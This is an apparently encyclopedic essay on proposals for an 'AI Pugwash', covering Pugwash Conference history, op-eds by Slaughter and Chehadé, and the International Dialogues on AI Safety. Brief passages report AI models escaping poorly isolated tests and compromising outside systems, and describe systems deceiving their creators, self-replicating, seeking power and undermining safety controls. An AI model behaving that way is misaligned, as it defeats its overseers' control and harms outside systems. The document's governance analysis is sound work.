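# Calls for an "AI Pugwash"

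## What the Pugwash Conferences were and what they achieved

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are meetings, held since 1957, at which scientists and public figures from rival countries discuss weapons and war as private individuals. During the Cold War they gave American and Soviet scientists a rare place to talk about nuclear weapons. Since 2023 several writers have proposed an "AI Pugwash", a body that would do something similar for artificial intelligence. Their designs differ, but the name's appeal comes from a belief that the conferences worked, and in particular that they helped bring about the nuclear treaties of the 1960s and 1970s, though historians are more cautious about this.

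### From a manifesto to a fishing village

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, Castle Bravo, was far more powerful than its designers expected, and radioactive fallout landed on a Japanese fishing boat outside the exclusion zone. Its crew fell ill and one man died. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, trace Pugwash to the alarm that followed, when scientists began to challenge official assurances that fallout posed little danger.

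In December 1954 the philosopher Bertrand Russell gave a BBC radio talk on the danger of nuclear war, and then drafted a declaration for eminent scientists to sign. Albert Einstein signed it days before he died. Russell released the Russell–Einstein Manifesto in London on 9 July 1955 with eleven signatories, all but one of whom had won or would later win a Nobel Prize. It called on scientists to meet and assess the dangers of weapons of mass destruction. According to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, an account drawn from Russell's archive, Russell worded the text to be acceptable on both sides of the Iron Curtain. But only one signatory, the Polish physicist Leopold Infeld, came from the Eastern bloc.

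The meeting took two more years to arrange. A plan to hold it in India collapsed with the Suez crisis of 1956, and money was short. Appeals to wealthy people in several countries brought in small contributions and refusals, according to *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019), Karnofsky's summary of a survey by the historian Paul Rubinson. Eventually the shipping magnate Aristotle Onassis and the steel magnate Cyrus Eaton each offered to pay if they could choose the place, and the scientists accepted Eaton's offer. Twenty-two scientists from ten countries met in July 1957 on Eaton's estate in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Seven were American and three Soviet; the rest came from Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia, Austria, China, France and Poland. They split into working groups on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists.

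Eaton also paid for the second and fifth conferences, but his friendliness towards the Soviet Union made the scientists look partisan to the American public, so they ended the arrangement. An Austrian foundation covered most of the cost of the third and fourth conferences, and in the 1960s the science academy of each host country paid. The American group estimated that it needed $50,000 for 1963, but in most years it managed on about half that.

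### How the meetings worked

A Continuing Committee, with five members at first and nine from 1958, chose the place, topics and participants for each conference. It invited scientists as individuals, not as representatives of a government or an institution. They met for three to five days, gave papers and argued over them in private, sometimes bad-temperedly. At the end they published a statement of their main findings and some broad recommendations, and the committee sent the proceedings free to heads of state and others. Some participants advised their governments or held senior posts in national academies, and could take what they had heard back to Moscow or Washington. Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran the organisation as secretary general until 1973, described it as an unofficial channel for airing ideas before governments took them up.

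This is called Track II diplomacy, meaning talks between people from rival countries who may know their governments well but do not represent them. Track I is official negotiation, and Track 1.5 is unofficial discussion that includes some officials. In *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Rani Martin (2022) distinguishes two ways Track II might reduce the risk of war. Participants may work out policies that officials are not free to explore, then take those ideas back to their own countries. Or they may come to trust one another and exchange information that makes an agreement easier to reach and more credible.

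Participants attended as individuals, but the Soviets were less independent of their government than the Americans were. The Soviet government controlled who could attend, monitored its delegates and hoped to use the conferences for propaganda, although this control had loosened by the mid-1960s. Kraft and colleagues cite a scholar who doubted in 1971 whether Pugwash always qualified as a non-governmental organisation, because Communist countries sent official delegations. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) describes periods when American delegates also kept in close contact with the White House, partly to look like worthwhile partners to the other side. In the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of an official arms control advisory board to hold bilateral talks with Soviet scientists under the Pugwash name. The difference in independence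 was therefore one of degree, though still large. It also had a benefit, since Soviet delegates who were close to the state had a way of reaching its leaders.

### The case for success, and who makes it

Pugwash and Rotblat shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for their efforts to reduce the role of nuclear weapons in world affairs and eventually eliminate them. The citation doesn't mention any treaty, but British Pugwash (2025), the organisation's British group, repeats a common view that the conferences prepared the way for the conventions on biological and chemical weapons and for three nuclear agreements: the partial test ban of 1963, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

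Klaus Gottstein, a German physicist and former science attaché who wrote a memoir of Pugwash, gives the same list in *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations* (2003), but says the conferences only "played useful background roles". He describes private exchanges that were more candid than official talks, and insights that reached policymakers quickly because of who attended. This is good testimony about what participants believed they were doing, but weak evidence that the conferences had an effect, since the passage about reaching policymakers comes from a description that Pugwash's own London office issued in 1995. In *Political problems facing governments in using scientific advice*, Gottstein and Matz (2007) admit that it is hard to say whether the more recent meetings had any impact on governments.

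Better evidence is difficult to get. Many of the relevant records remain classified, and Rubinson (2019), in *Pugwash literature review*, lists the privacy of the conferences among the obstacles to research. That privacy let participants speak freely, but it also meant they left few records. Kraft and colleagues borrow a distinction between direct influence on a state's policy and indirect influence on the climate of opinion around it. They think Pugwash arguably had indirect influence and may have had direct influence too. The treaties of 1963 and 1972, which historians connect with Pugwash most often, show how well the evidence supports each claim.

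### The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963

The treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. McMaster University says Pugwash played a "crucial role" in negotiating it, and Karnofsky reports that people closely involved in the talks directly credited the conferences.

The most specific contribution credited to Pugwash is the "black box", a sealed box of instruments that would monitor seismic activity remotely. According to British Pugwash, American and Soviet scientists developed the idea at a 1962 meeting. The boxes might have replaced some inspectors, which mattered because the official negotiations had stuck on verification. *Negotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), from ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, explains that the United States and Britain insisted on intrusive inspections, while the Soviet Union would accept only a ban without them.

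But the treaty left underground tests legal, and those are the tests for which seismic instruments matter most. The negotiators excluded them because the two governments could not agree on how to detect small ones, the problem that the black box was meant to solve. American opponents of a ban argued that the Soviets could shrink the seismic signal by a factor of 300 by testing in huge caverns. Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* describes this claim as somewhat exaggerated. An earlier Physics Today article on scientists in arms control describes how experts interpreted the same data along national lines. The Americans stressed the limits of monitoring, while the Soviets defended their government's claim that it would work.

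Other causes of the treaty are easier to document. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced a halt to testing in 1958, and President Eisenhower joined it five months later. According to Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* (2023), Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and anti-nuclear campaigner, offered in November 1962 to approach Khrushchev on President Kennedy's behalf. Cousins went back and forth between the two men, eased Khrushchev's suspicions and helped write the conciliatory speech Kennedy gave at American University. Talks opened in Moscow in July 1963. Pietrobon (2016), drawing on secret White House recordings, calls Cousins's role important and previously overlooked.

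Pugwash's influence was mostly indirect. The conferences were an early forum where scientists from both blocs compared what they knew about fallout, and fear of fallout was a large part of why people wanted a ban. That was a real contribution, but calling it a "crucial role in the negotiation" seems too strong.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972

The case that Pugwash had direct influence is stronger for the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The treaty limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defence sites each, and from 1974 to one, so that neither could shield its whole territory. It stayed in force until the United States withdrew in 2002.

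American scientists had two objections to defences against nuclear missiles. If one side builds them, the other's cheapest response is to build enough extra warheads to overwhelm them, which speeds up the arms race. And if both sides have defences, whoever strikes first gains an advantage, because that side then has to stop only the missiles that survived its attack. In a crisis, each side would therefore have a reason to strike first.

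The Americans brought this argument to Pugwash, where the Soviet participants at first rejected it. The case for Pugwash's influence is that the Americans persuaded the Soviet scientists, that those scientists then persuaded their leaders, and that the leaders accepted limits as a result. Rani Martin tests this step by step, relying mainly on *Unarmed Forces* (1999), a book by the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who worked in the Moscow archives.

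There is good evidence for the first step. In January 1964 the head of the Soviet delegation was, by most accounts, deeply sceptical. Later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans, he was more sympathetic, and two American scientists who met him before and after attributed the change to those meetings. At Pugwash, Soviet scientists heard from people they had come to trust that limits would be good for the Soviet Union too. They could have read the argument in American journals, but it would have appeared there as a case about American interests.

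The second step is plausible because Soviet participants had personal and institutional links to the leadership, but very little evidence survives of anyone appealing to leaders directly. There are hints that the leaders were listening. At a 1967 conference, a leading Soviet scientist spoke for limits and a Soviet military official spoke against them, and political leaders in Moscow learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials sat in on a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

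The claim could fail at the last step. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader by then, wanted an arms control success of almost any kind. American officials were making the same argument about stability before and during the formal talks. Soviet leaders may also have concluded that missile defence did not work, in which case they gave up nothing by limiting it. Rani Martin considers this last possibility about as likely as Evangelista's view that the scientists' advice was needed to tip the decision, yet still counts the treaty as a "big win" for Track II. A commenter on the study objected that these two judgements are hard to reconcile, which seems right. If the leaders were as likely as not to have agreed anyway, there is only an even chance that Pugwash changed the outcome, although there is a good case that it changed Soviet scientists' minds.

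The treaty improved relations and made later agreements easier, but the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly after 1972. *Pugwash in the 21st Century* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025) describes the organisation's "modest impact on world politics" alongside its considerable reputation. That seems about right for the two treaties Pugwash has the strongest claim to have influenced.

### What a copy could borrow

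Pugwash benefited from its circumstances as well as its design. In 1957 Soviet and American scientists had almost no other place to discuss security policy, and by the time negotiations on missile defence began, Soviet leaders already wanted an agreement. The founders of a new body can copy the design but cannot arrange either of these circumstances.

Organisers of an AI Pugwash would do best to copy the conferences at their original size. Pugwash grew from 22 people in 1957 to 175 in 1962, and much of the persuasion over missile defence happened in smaller side meetings. Organisers can also keep their independence if they are willing to accept less funding. Pugwash gave up its first patron to protect its neutrality and then struggled for money for years. Participants have to come from the rival states themselves. Russell thought the committee work of 1957 was less of an achievement than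 the fact that people from both sides had met unofficially and in a friendly spirit.

Pugwash closed its sessions but published statements. In the 1980s the American and Soviet academies of sciences set up paired committees on security that were more confidential. According to Gottstein, they worked without publicity, made no agreements or joint declarations, and reported only to their two governments. The committees met twice a year, and repeated meetings may be the easiest feature to undervalue. The head of the Soviet delegation was not persuaded when he first heard out the Americans on missile defence at the January 1964 Pugwash conference, and persuading him took several more conversations.

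## Op-eds that proposed a Pugwash for AI

In July 2023, *AI's Pugwash Moment*, by Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé, called for a new Pugwash movement devoted to artificial intelligence. Chehadé made a second proposal on his own in April 2024. The two proposals share little beyond the name, and only the later one is similar in size to the first Pugwash conference, held in 1957.

### A movement to connect existing efforts

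Slaughter, a former director of policy planning at the US State Department, went on to head the think tank New America. Chehadé ran ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, from 2012 to 2016. They concede that AI differs from nuclear weapons because it offers as much promise as danger, and in 2023 they thought its power to destroy was "still more theoretical than real". But they think both technologies threaten humanity's existence, and they want scientists, technologists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI.

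The movement could build on the AI principles or guidelines that the United States, the European Union, the OECD and UNESCO had already published. It would connect the relevant organisations, decide which measures were necessary and see that they took effect widely.

Most of the essay is about the institutions this would require. Slaughter and Chehadé take a list of four functions from *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023): ensuring that AI is safe, spreading its benefits, harmonising regulation and managing geopolitical risks. They ask what kind of network would suit each.

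For safety they propose a "cumulation network", in which a central hub gathers information from many institutions. Their examples include Wikipedia, the incident reporting system of the US cybersecurity agency, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate science for governments. Such a hub can detect problems but cannot act on them quickly, so they also want an international institution with the power to make and carry out decisions. Their example is "a functioning UN Security Council", and by specifying "functioning" they admit how hard this would be.

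Slaughter and Chehadé want to spread the benefits of AI through a network with many scattered members, so that ideas can come from anywhere, and a few hubs that put the ideas into practice and prevent exploitation. Each hub might serve a region or one of the UN's development goals. For regulation, they propose the loosest structure, a network with many hubs, because they think AI is too broad and moves too fast for one central regulator, or even several. They call this arrangement "digital co-governance".

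They model this on how the internet is governed. Researchers, with support from the US government and early internet businesses, set up several institutions with limited jobs. For instance, the World Wide Web Consortium develops web standards, ICANN manages domain names, and the Internet Governance Forum hosts policy discussions. Companies, engineers and other interested groups write the rules together, and Slaughter and Chehadé credit this system with keeping the internet stable. They also think it can handle political questions. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian authorities pressed ICANN to remove Russia's .ru domain from the internet's master directory, but ICANN declined.

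That is good evidence that the internet's institutions can withstand political pressure, but it is less encouraging as a model for AI safety. In the .ru case the institutions protected the internet by refusing to act, whereas a safety body would sometimes have to stop somebody. The incentives also differ, because anyone who adopts an internet protocol can connect to everyone else who uses it, while a company that adopts an expensive safety rule may fall behind a competitor that ignores it. The internet is a reasonable model for harmonising regulation, which is how Slaughter and Chehadé use it, but not for restraining anyone.

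Slaughter and Chehadé assign no network to geopolitical risk, although this is the function closest to what the Pugwash Conferences did. Ho and colleagues connect this function with monitoring whether countries comply with agreements and with controlling inputs such as computing power. Slaughter and Chehadé mention the Cold War rivals who met in 1957 but don't say how their movement would bring the United States and China together.

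### Two dozen independent scientists

Chehadé (2024), in *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy*, is more critical of existing initiatives, which he calls uncoordinated. He argues that governments are too slow to write guardrails for AI and companies are too busy competing. He adds that both need guardrails themselves, because either could misuse AI for surveillance, warfare or influence over the public.

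He therefore wants a "Pugwash Conference for AI scientists" with no more than two dozen participants from all the key countries developing advanced AI. His model participant is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google to speak freely about AI's promise and dangers. The scientists would write a framework of guardrails for companies to adopt voluntarily, and governments would turn it into law only when necessary.

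| | Slaughter and Chehadé | Chehadé |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Experts from many fields and every continent | At most two dozen AI scientists from the leading AI countries |
| Task | Connect existing initiatives and agree on a common framework | Write a new framework of guardrails |
| Independence | No special condition; governments and companies are partners | Free of special interests, geopolitical pressure and the profit motive |
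| Enforcement | Self-governing networks, plus an international institution with power to act | Voluntary adoption by companies, then law if necessary |

Chehadé's proposal changed most on enforcement. In 2023 he thought the world still needed an institution that could make and implement decisions, but nine months later he was relying on companies to volunteer. The smaller conference is easier to imagine, since two dozen people can argue in one room, as they did in 1957. But he doesn't say who would choose them or who would pay, and Pugwash was short of money for years.

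### Other writers who cite Pugwash

New America published *To Ensure a Responsible AI Future, We Need Global Cooperation* on 20 November 2024, as the government-backed AI safety institutes of several countries met for the first time as a network. The think tank argued that meetings of technical experts from government bodies are not enough. It planned dialogues for 2025 with civil society groups in the United States, the European Union, Asia and the Global South, and it wanted academics, policymakers and business leaders to take part in such work too. The post cites Pugwash as "loose inspiration". New America kept the idea of regular conversation across borders, but it didn't ask for a small group, for scientists or for delegates from rival powers, and it named no participants.

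Other pieces mention Pugwash mostly as an example. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites the conferences while calling for forums where experts from many disciplines can discuss military AI openly. In Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Nathan Gardels compares them with a Venice meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an existing series. Before any of these pieces, Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, urged AI practitioners to lay the groundwork for Track II, or unofficial, diplomacy on AI weapons.

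Two other essays resemble calls for an AI Pugwash but don't propose one. In May 2023, the chemist John Polanyi, a Nobel laureate and member of the Canadian Pugwash Group, praised Hinton's warnings in *We owe a debt to scientists who are willing to warn us*. He recalls a gathering of scientists in Moscow in the winter of 1960, evidently the Pugwash conference held there that year. Leo Szilard, a physicist who had helped start the American atomic bomb project, proposed that the two sides disarm until each had a single bomb, buried under the other's capital. When the discussion turned to inspections, a Soviet academician asked whether the visitors had come to Moscow to insult their hosts, and the debate stopped. It resumed after Szilard told a story about two officers who meet with pistols drawn, neither sure that the other has heard of the armistice, until one dares to lower his weapon. The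 anecdote shows what such meetings could do, but Polanyi never names Pugwash or proposes an equivalent for AI.

Thomas Greminger, director of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), doesn't mention Pugwash either in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He supports a Global Compact on Extreme AI Risk, under which states would agree on definitions of extreme risks, minimum safeguards and ways to respond together. The compact would give scientists no special role.

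### The argument from precedent

Of these writers, Chehadé makes the fullest case for putting scientists in charge. He argues that governments cannot regulate AI fast enough and that companies racing each other will neglect safety. Scientists, he says, designed successful guardrails for nuclear weapons, DNA research and the internet because they understood what they had created and how it might develop. He concludes that AI scientists should design the guardrails for AI.

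Chehadé's evidence about governments is the EU's AI Act, which he expected to be out of date by the time it took effect. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October 2026 that the law was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, though her position gives her reason to defend it. Even if Chehadé is right about the law, a framework written by scientists at a single conference would age just as fast. They would have to keep meeting, as the Pugwash scientists did, but he describes only one "seminal" event.

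The claim about companies is plausible, but it later creates a problem for his own plan. His argument depends mostly on the three precedents, which differ more than he acknowledges.

Chehadé credits Pugwash with preparing the way for the non-proliferation treaties, which he believes kept the world from being destroyed. Historians claim much less. Even with better evidence of its influence, Pugwash would be a precedent for advising governments, not for keeping them in reserve as Chehadé proposes. Governments owned the weapons, negotiated the treaties and decided whether to obey them. The Pugwash scientists gave them ideas but did not write rules for anyone to adopt.

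The Asilomar conference fits his plan much better because scientists there wrote the rules for their own work. In the summer of 1974, a group of researchers published a letter asking colleagues to suspend some genetic engineering experiments. Genetic Literacy Project's *In 1974, genetic engineers called for a moratorium on potentially dangerous technology* (2023) describes it as the first such letter in the history of science. In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. Governments later built on these guidelines.

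But they had advantages that AI scientists lack. Most of the researchers worked in universities and depended on public grants, so when the US National Institutes of Health issued its own guidelines in 1976, it could make them a condition of funding. Genentech, one of the first companies to commercialise the technique, was founded only that year. In 2006 the astronomer Martin Rees already expected another voluntary moratorium to be harder to achieve, according to Physics Today's *Martin Rees* (2006). AI researchers and others tried one in March 2023, with an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, but the leading laboratories carried on.

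Engineers led by Vint Cerf wrote the internet's protocols, and the world adopted them voluntarily because doing so was in everybody's interest. In an earlier essay, Chehadé and Slaughter acknowledge that the US government supported the researchers from the start.

Chehadé also leaves out the failures. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and several concern early attempts by scientists or officials to control the bomb. Before the bomb existed, Szilard campaigned for physicists to keep their fission research secret, and one of these works describes his success as limited or ambiguous. Niels Bohr appealed to Churchill and Roosevelt for international control, but the formal American plan that eventually followed collapsed. Chehadé's cases show that scientists can sometimes write good rules, but not how often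 they do, and only Asilomar comes close to the sequence he has in mind.

### Companies in competition

Governments built nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are building the most advanced AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and the other between the United States and China. A company that accepts a costly guardrail while its rivals refuse may fall behind. The weakest point in Chehadé's plan is that he trusts companies to adopt the guardrails, even though he cites this competition as the reason they can't be trusted to write them.

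In October 2026, after AI models had escaped from poorly isolated tests and compromised outside systems, some 400 scientists from 34 countries signed an open letter. The signatories included Hinton, Chehadé's model participant. According to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026), they considered the companies' voluntary commitments inadequate and asked for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of serious incidents. They also wanted companies to adopt such standards immediately, while governments worked on formal oversight. Chehadé proposed a similar order of events, but he regards oversight as a last resort, while the signatories regard it as necessary.

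The best defence of Chehadé's plan is that industries have sometimes regulated themselves when companies stood to lose by staying out. Ferguson recounts that in the 1890s, private safety certificates from Underwriters Laboratories became a requirement in practice because building codes, insurers and retailers relied on them. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, every American nuclear utility joined an industry safety institute. Ferguson quotes Andy Hall, who thinks such systems need independent experts, consequences for refusing to take part, enough members to prevent free-riding, and backing from a regulator, insurer or court.

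Two dozen scientists could supply the expertise for a framework, but someone else would have to enforce it. The US government has so far been reluctant to do so. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, and in June President Trump signed an order that only asks some companies to submit powerful models for a voluntary review 30 days before release. A scientists' framework would probably have to rely on insurers, large customers or other governments to put pressure on companies that refuse it. It might still be worth writing as a draft for later laws, much as the Asilomar guidelines were.

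### Scientists on the payroll

Chehadé trusts scientists because they understand what they have made. But many of the people who best understand the most advanced AI work for the companies that make it, and his condition of independence would exclude them. Hinton gained the freedom to speak when he left Google, but anyone who leaves a company also loses access to its unreleased models. Ho and colleagues raise a similar worry about an international project for safety research. The project might not get enough access to the models, and it might do more harm than good by drawing safety researchers away from the leading laboratories. Their own paper illustrates how hard it is to separate independent scientists from company employees, since three of its eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind, one worked at OpenAI, and another was a contractor for OpenAI.

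Independence from governments is no easier to secure. In China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), Yaqi Li observes that Chinese institutions working on AI governance are closer to the state than Western ones. This gives their researchers more influence at home, but Western colleagues can't always tell whether they are hearing a personal view or an official one. American researchers who take part in unofficial talks with China have the opposite problem, because they seldom mix with the policy experts who brief Congress.

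Organisers could relax the condition. Pugwash benefited from having Soviet delegates who were close to their government, and an AI conference could invite company scientists to speak for themselves in private if they declared their interests. Participants would then be better informed, and the company scientists could take arguments back to the people who decide what to build. But this would reduce public trust, which Chehadé considers most important of all. Closed meetings attended by company employees would convince few people that the rules were free of commercial motives.

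The choice of scientists would also affect the conference's conclusions. Yann LeCun, another pioneer of the field, did not sign the October letter and attributes the recent incidents to engineering failures, not existential risk. A conference of people who agree with Hinton would reach agreement sooner, but it would have trouble persuading anyone who sides with LeCun.

### Civilian uses and the nuclear analogy

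Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, but AI has uses throughout the economy. Many of the critics Hatz cites regard this as a reason to distrust lessons from nuclear history. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited each side to a fixed number of sites, but a limit on AI might also affect medicine or ordinary software, and inspectors would struggle to tell permitted systems from forbidden ones.

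Inter Press Service reported in 2026 that Karen Hallberg, the Argentine physicist who is president of the Pugwash Conferences, pointed out that nuclear fission is also "dual-use", since it has brought advances in energy and medicine along with the bomb. Her comparison answers part of this objection, but it is limited because inspectors can track nuclear material far more easily than software.

A more convincing reply is to narrow the agenda. Hatz finds that proposals for arms control in military AI often concentrate on specific capabilities that both sides want to limit and can verify. The scientists who wrote in October 2026 also kept to one problem, the containment of models capable of cyberattacks. A small conference could address a problem that narrow without touching most civilian uses of AI. The broad movement that Slaughter and Chehadé describe could not easily leave those out, because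 part of its purpose is to spread the benefits of AI.

Some critics object to the nuclear comparison. *Today's AI Threat*, published by CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, likens the danger from AI to nuclear winter, not nuclear war. It warns that treating AI as the equivalent of a sudden nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous. Other critics note that experts and governments disagree about the risks of AI, whereas after Hiroshima nobody doubted what the bomb could do. Hatz replies that even a loose comparison can be useful, because nuclear history gives people concepts for thinking about rivalry between powers, and because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

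According to one study in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a common interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. By the same account, a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what would make their competition stable. American and Soviet scientists reached such an understanding of missile defence by arguing about it, at Pugwash and in smaller meetings. At an AI Pugwash, scientists from rival countries could attempt the same before anyone had settled who should enforce the rules. Neither proposal includes that task. Slaughter and Chehadé want a movement to coordinate existing efforts, and Chehadé, writing alone, wants a committee to write guardrails.

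## The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) is the existing body that most resembles the early Pugwash Conferences. It is a series of small meetings at which Chinese, Western and other scientists discuss extreme risks from AI. The series began in October 2023, between Chehadé's two op-eds, and reached its fifth meeting in April 2026. Participants have signed a joint statement every time, and at least twice they have presented it to senior Chinese officials in person. There is much less evidence that any government or company has acted on these statements.

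### Advice for organisers

The first meeting took place on 31 October 2023. On the same day, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published *International AI safety dialogues*, which gives detailed advice on how to run such events. Fynn Heide helped develop the first dialogue and went on to co-found the Safe AI Forum, which runs the series, according to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page from FAR.AI, the AI safety organisation that first housed the project. The advice is therefore better read as a plan from inside the project than as an outside assessment.

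The meetings Guest and colleagues have in mind are about catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't do what their makers intend. The participants are mostly technical people, at least some of them from American and Chinese institutions, and none officially represents a government. Guest and colleagues' main historical case is Pugwash, which has been written about extensively. They also draw on the Asilomar conference, a series of workshops about AI ethics between Eastern and Western countries, and handbooks for Track II diplomacy, which mostly deal with violent conflicts.

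They acknowledge weaknesses in the Pugwash case, which is decades old and involved few Chinese scientists. But they suspect that the Cold War Soviet Union is a better guide to today's China than the China of that period. They are less careful about what Pugwash achieved, and repeat without examination the usual claim that it deserves credit for the treaties of 1963 and 1972.

Most of what Guest and colleagues borrow concerns how participants talk to each other. They propose that participants be free to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. They are less sure about keeping the guest list secret. Secrecy protects people who might suffer for attending, and they recall that President Johnson's administration kept away from Pugwash for fear that opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges. But well-known names give a meeting credibility, and Paul Berg, the main organiser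 of Asilomar, thought that inviting journalists had kept its guidelines from looking like the work of a secretive group. As a compromise, Guest and colleagues would publicly name only some attendees. They think hiding the others from governments would be neither possible nor desirable.

They expect most of a meeting's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own institutions, but they also see a use for a published summary. If developers in each country believe that those in the other will ignore safety, neither group has much reason to make sacrifices for it. A joint summary shows both groups that experts in the other country are worried too.

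They look for participants who will follow the rules, think beyond official positions and have connections to the institutions that the meeting hopes to influence. They would also invite people from third countries, so that the event looks less like a contest between the United States and China. But of the ten countries that produce the most AI research, only India is neither one of the two rivals nor a clear American ally, so inviting more countries can easily tilt the meeting against China.

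Guest and colleagues also describe how a dialogue could do harm. Researchers who discuss safety in detail may reveal how to build more powerful systems, which could speed up the race and add competitors to it. Companies that fear leaks may refuse to send anyone. Guest and colleagues suggest prohibiting participants from sharing technical specifics, favoring conceptual topics, and perhaps leaving out researchers who work on the most advanced systems. But they think the danger is small, because researchers can already publish what they want to share and are likely to be guarded in front of colleagues from a rival country.

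The political risk seems more serious. Observers may regard the participants as disloyal, and officials may suspect them of conducting foreign policy without permission. People associated with Pugwash lost influence in this way. Guest and colleagues propose that participants speak only for themselves and avoid discussing the wider relationship between their countries. They also propose inviting some people who are hawkish about the other side.

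They also warn, from their own experience, that people who hear how dangerous AI could become sometimes become more eager to build it. Partly for this reason, they advise against dwelling on military uses, where each side tends to treat the other's gain as its own loss.

### Five meetings

Four scientists convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, who chairs the government-backed International AI Safety Report; Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua University in Beijing; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Bengio and Yao have won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The dates and places of the first four meetings below come from IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*. Those of the fifth come from *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害*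 (2026), an announcement by Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded.

| Meeting | Place and date | Conveners or hosts | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford | Ditchley Park, 31 October 2023 | Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang | The case for global cooperation |
| Beijing | Aman Summer Palace, 10–11 March 2024 | Safe AI Forum, then a project of FAR.AI | Red lines |
| Venice | Casa dei Tre Oci, 5–8 September 2024 | Safe AI Forum and the Berggruen Institute | Institutions, safety checks and funding |
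| Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | Safe AI Forum, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems |
| London | Royal Society, 17–19 April 2026 | Safe AI Forum and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Noema places the first meeting at Bletchley Park, probably a confusion with the British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened there the next day. The organisers chose the date in the hope of informing talks between governments. The Oxford statement gave little detail. Its signatories called coordinated action on research and governance critical, and the statement was new only in that Chinese and Western scientists made it together.

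In Beijing, Geoffrey Hinton joined the signatories, and the group proposed specific red lines, or things that developers must never build an AI system to do. It wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. On the second day, the scientists took the proposal to senior Chinese officials and company heads.

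Red lines are of little use unless someone can tell when a developer is about to cross one, so in Venice the scientists proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. A model below the thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model exceeded them, its developer would have to submit a "safety case", a reasoned demonstration that the model's design makes harm improbable, and a government could require independent experts to approve the case before training continued or the model went into use. Monitoring would continue after release, because models may behave unpredictably when they interact with users and one another.

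The Venice signatories wanted national authorities to check developers and an international body to bring those authorities together. The body would ensure that every state adopted a minimum set of measures, and might eventually help enforce them by making market access conditional on compliance. The signatories also asked for independent funds for research on safety and verification, which should grow to a third of global spending on AI research and development. Verification might rely on outside audits, software records or mechanisms built into AI chips. Problems with verification had blocked a complete nuclear test ban in 1963, and the scientists hoped that better methods would let states check each other's claims without exposing secrets.

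The signatories at the Shanghai meeting stated that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts, and described cases as evidence. They repeated the call for red lines, adding that these should be verifiable, and asked for systems designed to be safe from the beginning.

The London meeting shifted the focus from AI that escapes control to people who misuse it. According to the statement that Tsinghua AIR published in Chinese and English, the signatories expected criminals, terrorists or lone individuals with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They thought some damage was already likely. They mainly proposed that governments and developers agree on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. During the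 delay, trusted defenders could use the model to find and fix weaknesses.

Unlike Chehadé, they wanted a legal compact for this rather than voluntary commitments alone. Delay matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and a developer cannot recall them after release. They also asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, and for research into removing the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data of open-weight models.

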